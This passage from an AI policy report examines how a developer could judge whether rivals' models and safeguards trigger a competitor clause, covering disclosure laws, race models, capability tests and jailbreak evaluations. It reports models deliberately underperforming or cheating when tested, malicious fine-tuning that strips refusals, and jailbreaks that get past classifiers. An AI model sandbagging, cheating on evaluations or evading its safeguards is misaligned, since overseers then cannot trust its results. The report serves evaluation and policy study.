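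The company can redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A rival may therefore learn that a passage on security exists but not what it contains.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It largely follows California's but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report serious incidents to the state. Legislators dropped an audit requirement from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

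The Illinois law does require audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that an auditor with no financial interest in the company must check its compliance each year, and that the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The permitted redactions are much the same as in California, judging by McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which was written shortly before the bill became law. A timeline by the software distributor Carahsoft lists January 2027 as the law's effective date, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* dates the duty to publish a framework from January 2028. Either way, no audit under the law will be available to a developer making a trigger finding in 2026 or 2027.

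These laws are most likely to expose a missing safeguard if the company had promised it. In California, the company would break the law by not following its framework, and again by claiming that it had. In Illinois, the auditor would have to report any material deviation from the framework. A company that never promised the safeguard could pass the audit without it, because the auditor checks the company against its own framework and the law's procedures. A rival could still notice the omission by comparing frameworks.

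Several other gaps would hide information needed to apply a competitor clause. Under California's definition, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes it available to others for use, so it need not publish a report on a model that only its staff use. It sends the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company need not report other thefts under that heading, even of its most dangerous model. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

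Anthropic has supported the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. For trigger findings, the laws mainly make published claims more trustworthy, because a company now takes a legal risk if it lies. They do much less to reveal what companies leave out.

### What silence proves

Economists have a well-known argument that a company's silence should count against it. Sanford Grossman made it in a 1981 paper on warranties and product quality, and Paul Milgrom made it the same year in *Good News and Bad News*. Both considered a seller who can prove how good a product is or say nothing, but cannot lie convincingly.

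Suppose companies' safeguards range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and outsiders assume that a silent company is average, at 50. Every company above 50 then gains by proving its quality. Outsiders realise that the companies still silent are all below 50 and lower their estimate to 25, so every company between 25 and 50 now gains by disclosing too. This continues until every company except the worst has a reason to disclose. If AI companies behaved this way, a developer could safely assume that any silent rival lacks safeguards.

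The result depends on companies losing nothing by publishing proof of their safeguards. But publishing takes staff time, and it may help attackers or give away trade secrets. If these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 30 points, only companies above 60 benefit from publishing. A company at 60 ends up with 30 points if it publishes, and also with 30 if it stays silent, because it is then judged as the average of all companies between 0 and 60. So 60% of companies stay silent, including some that are better than average. If publishing means losing 50 points or more, no company publishes, and readers can't infer anything from silence.

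Outsiders must also know that the company has evidence it could disclose. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent company may simply have none. In the same example, with free proof, suppose half the companies have never measured their safeguards and outsiders cannot tell which. Companies that have measured them now disclose only scores above about 41, and the silent companies also average about 41, only slightly worse than the overall average of 50. This fits AI quite well, because a company may have good safeguards but no convincing test of them.

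A company also has less reason to disclose its safeguards if its audience doesn't care about them. A customer choosing a coding assistant may pay for a higher capability score but not for better protection against theft. A rival with a competitor clause does care, and it could weaken its own protections if a well-protected company stays silent, which gives that company a reason to disclose. But proof detailed enough to convince the rival is also the most likely to reveal something useful to it.

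There is some evidence that companies protect their models without disclosing it. In 2023 and 2024, a number of companies promised the US government that they would protect their models' weights. An earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite found that 11 of 16 had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, 8 now disclose their measures, some only after the index team began asking about them. Some may have introduced new measures in the meantime, but at least a few had probably been protecting their models all along.

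A company's silence about its protections is stronger evidence that they are weak when it could describe them with little harm to itself. Wan and colleagues believe that a company can describe its theft protections in general terms with minimal loss of security, and note that Anthropic and Google do so even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other facts. If a company refuses a direct request for even a general description when its peers have given one, its protections are somewhat more likely to be weak. Withholding the configuration of its servers is not evidence of weakness. Neither refusal amounts to the rigorous confirmation that OpenAI's clause demands, and silence about an unreleased model is not evidence of whether the model exists.

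### Private exchange through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies could tell each other things they would not publish. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI.

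The agreement is useful for defence because if one company discovers a way to trick models into giving dangerous answers, the others can fix the same weakness. But it doesn't oblige members to let rivals inspect their test results or security, which a trigger finding would require.

The Forum's membership is a bigger limitation. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, five were members. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not, and these four were among the lowest-graded companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. The channel therefore works best between companies that already publish a fair amount, and it doesn't include those whose safeguards are most in doubt. This may change, since in 2026 the Forum announced plans to share information with a broader range of outside parties, according to Anthropic.

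Competition law also restricts what members can discuss. In the United States and the European Union, rivals that exchange sensitive details about future products, costs or release plans risk an accusation of collusion, even if they mean well. Companies could defend a warning about a security flaw fairly easily, but would find it much harder to defend a discussion of an unreleased model's capabilities, release date and safeguard spending, especially if one of them then cut its safeguards as a result. They could reduce the risk by having lawyers present or by giving the information to an independent third party that passes on only a conclusion.

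Even if OpenAI lawfully learned about a rival through a confidential exchange, it could hardly share that information to support an adjustment, as section 4.3 requires.

### Proving a test result without revealing the model

Engineers are working on ways to lower the cost of proof. One method uses secure hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An audit could work like this:

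1. The company loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads an encrypted test.
2. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the model and the test program.
3. It runs the test, releases only the score, and signs a certificate that ties the score to the fingerprints.
4. A rival checks the signature. It learns the score but sees neither the model nor the questions.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and ran standard benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Another approach, the zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The company produces a short proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, and anyone can check it without seeing the model. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters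 in under 15 minutes, but a thorough safety test can involve thousands of long runs of a much larger model.

Secure hardware is faster and closer to practical use. Its weakness is that the company under examination may own the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems using equipment that costs less than $1,000. In some cases these included the keys that sign the certificates. A company with such a key could forge a good result, so a sceptical rival would want the test to run on a machine that a neutral party controls.

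Even a perfect certificate would show only that a given model got a given score on a given test. It would not show that the company had tried hard to elicit the model's abilities, and unless the company also certified its live service, customers might be using a different model. The method is better suited to filters and refusals, which are software, than to staff vetting or data-centre locks. No certificate can rule out that the company has another, more dangerous model.

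### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

More information about competitors reduces the chance of a false trigger, but formal models of technology races suggest that it can also do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches this conclusion.

In their model, *n* teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster for everyone. Each team also has a degree of enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

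Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose if every team did what was best for itself. The safety level is capped at 1 in each case.

- If no team knows any capability, not even its own, all choose μ/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1).
- If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

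The last rule shows why openness can be dangerous. A leader with a very small lead must cut its safety almost to zero, because otherwise the second team could overtake it by being slightly more reckless. If nobody knows who is ahead, no team has that reason to cut safety so far. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Range of capability (μ) and enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
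|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The first row fits the paper's general conclusion that the danger rises as teams know more. The second row is a partial exception, because teams that already know their own capability are safer if they also know each other's. The second row is more relevant to AI companies, which know a lot about their own models. In both rows, teams are safest when they know nothing, but that isn't an option for AI companies.

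Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used a more flexible model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They vary how decisive a small lead is, and the better-performing team does not always win. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. Whether revealing capabilities helps depends partly on what is revealed. Rivals who discover that they are far apart can put more effort into safety, while those who discover that they are close race harder.

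Both models simplify the race to a single contest with one prize, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to each other. The models also vary what teams know about capabilities, but not about safeguards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows its rivals' capabilities can work out how cautious they will be. A real developer may know that a rival's capabilities match its own without knowing how careful the rival is. If it assumes the worst, it may cut its own safeguards unnecessarily.

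Applying a competitor clause requires knowing both how capable a rival's system is and how strong its safeguards are, and the race models give a reason to handle these two kinds of information differently. News that a rival has nearly caught up could speed up the race even if no one ever invokes a clause. Proof that the rival's safeguards are strong removes a reason for a company to weaken its own, and the rival could in principle provide that proof without revealing how far its latest system has advanced.

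## Comparing capabilities from outside

A developer that distrusts a rival's published scores, or can't find any, can test the rival's model itself if the rival has released it. If the test understates the model's ability, the developer may miss a case where its competitor clause applies and leave its safeguards unchanged. A test that overstates the ability can cause a false trigger, where the developer mistakenly finds that the clause applies and may weaken its safeguards for no good reason.

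### Testing a rival's model step by step

The developer has to get access to the competitor's model, choose tests that correspond to the capability threshold, elicit the model's full ability, and test its own model the same way.

A developer usually needs a paid account to test a rival's closed model. AI companies' terms of service have commonly barred customers from using a service to build a competing model or to get around its protections, so the developer may need the rival's permission for the most informative tests. Because questions about pathogens or break-ins look like misuse, a rival that monitors its customers well may close the account. The questions also pass through the rival's servers, so the developer may be able to use a test only once if it was kept secret to stay out of training data.

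Choosing the tests is difficult because a threshold describes a real-world effect. OpenAI's High level for biology is about whether a novice could create a known biological threat, and nobody can run that experiment. Testers instead ask about harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. A good score doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold. A poor score is stronger evidence that it hasn't, but only if the testers drew out everything the model could do.

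Old tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. If two models both score 92%, one may still be far more capable than the other.

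Contamination is more dangerous for a trigger finding because it makes a rival look stronger than it is. If the test questions and answers were in the rival's training data, its model may reproduce the answers without solving the problems. A model with web access can also look up the solutions during the test.

Refusals make a model look less capable than it is, since a refusal counts as a wrong answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it would not answer them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to comply and trained it further in biology. It then scored above their human-expert baseline of about 20%.

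A developer can usually make a version of its own model that doesn't refuse, but a rival is unlikely to provide such a version of its model. To test the rival's model, the developer can try tricks that get past the refusals, or break a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts. Both methods take skill, and a model may answer less well when it has been tricked into answering. If the developer compares these answers with those of its own unrestricted model, it will probably underrate the rival's model.

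Some models detect that they are being tested and may deliberately do badly. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning, and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can raise a score. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a list of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A competitor testing a model through a paid account usually couldn't see its full reasoning or get the developer to answer questions.

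Equal conditions matter because the number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 5% for one attempt and 46% for twelve. A developer that gave a rival's model twelve attempts and its own model one could make two identical models look very different.

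The tools a model can use also affect its results. The research organisation Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on several measures, but not on one that allowed five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent training had not focused on working under such limits. Identical settings can also be unfair, because a developer has often spent months adapting its prompts and tools to its own model. Testers would compare models more fairly if they gave each one the best setup they could find for it within the same budget, and published both setups.

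### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The closest precedent for a published comparability finding is a study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, conducted before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They examined how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and whether it would then be more dangerous than existing open models. OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model, not whether to relax its safeguards under section 4.3, but it had to answer much the same question about other developers' systems.

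OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and retrained gpt-oss using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols that another OpenAI model, o3, had altered to contain mistakes. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

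To limit contamination, Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with solutions to the challenges and any page containing a challenge's answer. For one biology test, PhD scientists wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory and that nobody could find online. The researchers kept 52 of these and compared the models with 12 human experts.

They compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. To see what web access would add to DeepSeek's model, they tested a commercial search product that appeared to run on it.

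| Test | The retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek with browsing |
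| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's scores on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities available to attackers but would not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

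The comparison has a large gap, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They did not give the Chinese models the malicious fine-tuning or the same tools, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. For OpenAI's purpose this was a fairly safe mistake, because better-trained rivals would have made gpt-oss's contribution look smaller. In a trigger finding, the same mistake would make a developer more likely to overlook a dangerous rival than to wrongly judge one dangerous. The comparison also doesn't show how the models would rank if an attacker put the same work into each, since some may improve more than others with further training.

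The cybersecurity results don't show how the model compares with other developers' models, because it was compared only with o3. Even the special training hardly helped. In 74% of its attempts, the model did not try to use its browser, and many failures came from poor time management or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

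The paper lists other weaknesses. Some results had margins of error several percentage points wide, most tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and the training data was small. Adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out might also have improved the model. Two of the Chinese models came out too late for the SecureBio tests, so that part of the comparison was out of date before publication. OpenAI also chose most of the tests and used one of its own models as the standard for comparison.

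The study is still a better template for a trigger finding than a table of published scores. It describes the attacker it assumed, reports results where gpt-oss was ahead, and states which way the unequal treatment probably biased the comparison. It also warns against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases in risk add up.

The results from Wallace and colleagues are now mostly of historical interest. In August 2025, every model they tested was well below High for cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), METR estimates that the length of task AI agents can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, where length is the time the task takes human professionals. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so a comparison even a few months old may no longer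 hold for a rival's newest model.

A developer would also need a different model for comparison today. OpenAI used o3 to argue that gpt-oss was below the threshold. To show that a rival's model had crossed the threshold, a developer would need to compare it with a model known to be above the threshold. OpenAI now has such models, but it has sometimes applied the High label as a precaution, and matching a model labeled that way would be weaker evidence.

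### Open, closed and unreleased models

A developer could do to any open-weight model what OpenAI did to gpt-oss. It can remove the refusals, train the model further, and run as many attempts as its budget allows, all while keeping secret test questions on its own computers. Because anyone can download the same model, others can repeat the work, and a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test the model without asking its maker.

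A developer testing a rival's closed model can use only the service the rival sells. It generally can't train the model as it likes or see all of the model's reasoning, and a filter outside the model may block an answer the model would have given. The rival can also change the service between the test and the finding. So the developer can rarely show that the model was incapable of something, even though it can show what the model did in a test.

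A developer can't test a competitor's unreleased model. A third party can, if the competitor allows it, but readers may learn very little. METR estimated that progress in Anthropic's models had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's chart apparently included unreleased models under labels such as "Model 4". In the forum thread *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay guessed that Model 4 was one of Anthropic's Mythos models, partly because it scored so well, and remarked that METR could share almost none of the data.

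Outsiders who infer a model's ability from the computing power used to train it can be misled. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far below outside estimates. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world. A rival with modest computing power may therefore be further ahead than it looks, and a very expensive training run doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

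### Putting different tests on one scale

Developers often publish results on different tests, which makes their scores hard to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score per model. It uses item response theory, a statistical method also common in school examinations, as the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In its usual form, the method assumes that

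*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *P* is the model's expected score, *C* its capability, *D* the difficulty of the test, and *a* how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results.

Suppose a rival scores 73% on test A and a developer's model scores 50% on test B, with *a* = 1 for both. Models that have taken both tests do much worse on B, and its fitted difficulty is two units higher than A's. A score of 73% puts the rival one unit above the difficulty of A. A score of 50% puts the developer's model at the difficulty of B, two units above A, so it is one unit ahead of the rival despite its lower score.

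The method works even if no model has taken every test, and anyone can apply it to published results. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger used public index scores to compare OpenAI's progress with Anthropic's. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast as before in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

Epoch AI's index gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4. A gap of 20 points between two models is very probably real, but a gap of three may not be. No score on the index marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The index averages over many skills, so a model can be behind overall but ahead in virology.

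METR's measure of task length has a similar limitation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed it to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the results for individual models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would probably shift two rivals' models in the same direction, so it would weaken a ranking of the two less than it would weaken a claim that one has crossed a fixed threshold.

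### What pretraining loss measures

Some researchers hope to compare models by pretraining loss, a more basic measure than test scores. Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in an enormous collection of writing and code. Pretraining loss measures how well it predicts text after this stage. In later training, mostly reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve problems, use tools and behave as an assistant.

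Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

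Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0. If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, the logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, and the loss is 1.39.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4, as in this case, means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity and loss contain the same information, and researchers often report the loss as "log-perplexity".

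Models that predict text better tend to be more capable, because predicting difficult text requires knowledge and some reasoning. A model that can work out what a program does will predict its next line better than one that has only learned which words are common. Loss also has no maximum score that models reach within a year, as they do on an ordinary test. It has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows how low it is.

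### OpenAI's proposal for a common measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using this number to compare developers and argued that it could inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. OpenAI measured its models on internal code that was not in their training data. The table uses the figures as KIberblick reports them and adds the average probability (geometric mean) that each loss implies.

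| OpenAI model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

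Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until it had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. The developers would then set the next limit.

The data also showed how quickly OpenAI was progressing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) covers 13 models and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how one draws the trend.

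Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses, including that OpenAI's numbers can't be compared directly with another company's. Even if two companies used the same text, they might divide it into different tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −200 for each. If one company divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their models' losses are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference is about as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's current models, but it comes entirely from how the companies divide the text.

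Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI's internal code is a good test for OpenAI because few outsiders have seen it, but for the same reason no other company can use it. Models might have trained on any public text. A neutral body could test every company's models on a secret text, but the companies would have to give that body access to their pretrained models, which they rarely release.

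OpenAI's own series is also open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI admits the test text was small. It also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years apart, have similar losses, yet nobody who used both would call them comparable.

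### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's post twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, and can't tell from them which company has the better pretrained model.

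Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The examples Faisal reports combine each company's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
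| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o despite an almost identical loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the same scores for this pair and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. A limit based only on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

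Anthropic runs the index that produced the scores, and it was arguing against its competitor's proposal. But the 22-point gap is much larger than the typical margin of error on Epoch AI's version, and OpenAI doesn't dispute the basic point. Pachocki had already acknowledged that reasoning step by step makes models much more capable without lowering their loss.

Trends in loss and capability can also diverge. OpenAI's loss trend suddenly accelerated, but METR found no matching break in its own capability index or Epoch AI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers, who suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that this ability can raise test scores when loss hardly changes.

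Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company that wanted to stay within a limit could pretrain a smaller model and rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Lorica reports that Anthropic warns companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods. In a comparison between competitors, a company might choose test text that made its model look weaker or stronger, unless someone else controlled the text.

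Kaplan regards loss as a rough lower limit on a model's ability, because later training can greatly improve a strong pretrained model. So if a neutral body found that a rival's loss was as low as a developer's own, that would still be some evidence that the rival could build an equally capable system. It would not show that the rival had done so, or that the system could help with a biological weapon. A high loss would not rule out a dangerous model, as o3's large lead over GPT-4o shows.

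Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models that outsiders can't access. If rival companies admitted the same auditors and accepted the same tests, this could also make unreleased models much easier to compare.

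### Which comparisons are reliable

A developer can now be fairly confident about large differences in general ability between released models and about what an open-weight model can do after serious elicitation, but it can't reliably rank two closed models with similar scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest survey of the field, finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

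Under a competitor clause, how confidently a developer can judge a rival model's capabilities depends heavily on the kind of danger. Cybersecurity is the easiest area to judge because a demonstration can closely match what the threshold describes. If a released model finds previously unknown flaws in well-defended software and turns them into working attacks, contamination can't explain the result, and the developer doesn't have to guess what a test score means. One such success would not establish that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level, but a series of them without human help might.

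In biology, testers can't ethically carry out the dangerous task, so they have to rely on substitute tests. A developer could reasonably conclude that a rival's model matches its own at laboratory troubleshooting if both were tested on new questions, with similar tools and without refusals. To conclude that the rival's model has also crossed the threshold, the developer has to be right that its own model has, and developers have often been unsure of that.

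AI research is the hardest area to judge from outside. Coding tests show whether a released model could be useful to researchers, but not how much it speeds up the rival's own work. The models that matter most may also be unannounced.

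## Comparing safeguards from outside

A developer with good evidence that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own would still have to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. How much it can find out depends on the kind of safeguard. Anyone with an account can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but outsiders can't lawfully test the company's security by trying to steal the model. They can also test how often a released model misbehaves, but not whether the company would notice the misbehavior.

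### Protection against misuse

Companies have four main ways to keep customers from misusing a model. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They run classifiers, separate programs that scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. They monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, so staff can investigate a customer and close the account. They also use vetted access, reserving the most dangerous abilities for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

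Outsiders mostly rely on jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. These tests are good at measuring refusals and classifiers, because both act on a single message within seconds. Account monitoring is harder to test, because it can take days and often depends on many messages together. If a tester sends 200 questions about nerve agents and keeps the account, nobody may have noticed, or an employee may have looked and recognised the tester as a researcher. An ordinary account also reveals little about vetted access, because the tester can see that an ability is locked but not how easily a criminal could unlock it by inventing a company.

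This blind spot can reverse a comparison. Suppose 3% of jailbreak attempts succeed on one service, which never closes accounts, and 6% succeed on another, which bans customers after five attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts on the first service has a 95% chance of at least one success, while an attacker on the second has a 27% chance before being banned. A jailbreak test would rank the first service as safer. That ranking might be right if banned attackers can easily open new accounts, but the test doesn't measure this either.

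An outside test also can't show which layer of protection blocked a request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's latest flagship model, for which OpenAI provided several versions with different safeguards switched on. One test asked for help evading the checks DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The model refused every request with all the production safeguards on, but an early version refused only 2.1% with the biological classifiers off. Previous models had refused every request in the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

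A rival with a paid account would have seen a 100% refusal rate both before and after the repair. Yet the early version had almost no protection beyond its classifiers on this task, and SecureBio notes that attackers may bypass classifiers and that companies may turn them off for trusted customers. Two services with identical test results can therefore differ widely in how badly they fail once someone gets past the classifiers.

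### What a jailbreak result proves

The closest public match to the comparison in OpenAI's clause is a test in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing.

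Two days earlier, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%, and found no model fully resistant. This result is less encouraging than FAR.AI's, but the two are compatible, because a model can occasionally leak some information and still be too expensive to jailbreak reliably. However, a developer could cite Cisco to call a rival unsafe or FAR.AI to call itself safe.

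A shared way of grading failures would make this harder. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed one in November 2026. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, much as security engineers rate software flaws. A prompt that anyone can copy to get help with every kind of dangerous request would rate far higher than a jailbreak that takes an expert a week and extracts one textbook fact.

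A successful jailbreak is strong evidence that attackers could beat a model's refusals and classifiers on the day of the test. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they couldn't, because the result also depends on the testers' skill. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests with cash prizes for jailbreaks. In its November 2026 contest, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model, according to the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The other three quarters, working alone, might have concluded that every model they tried was safe.

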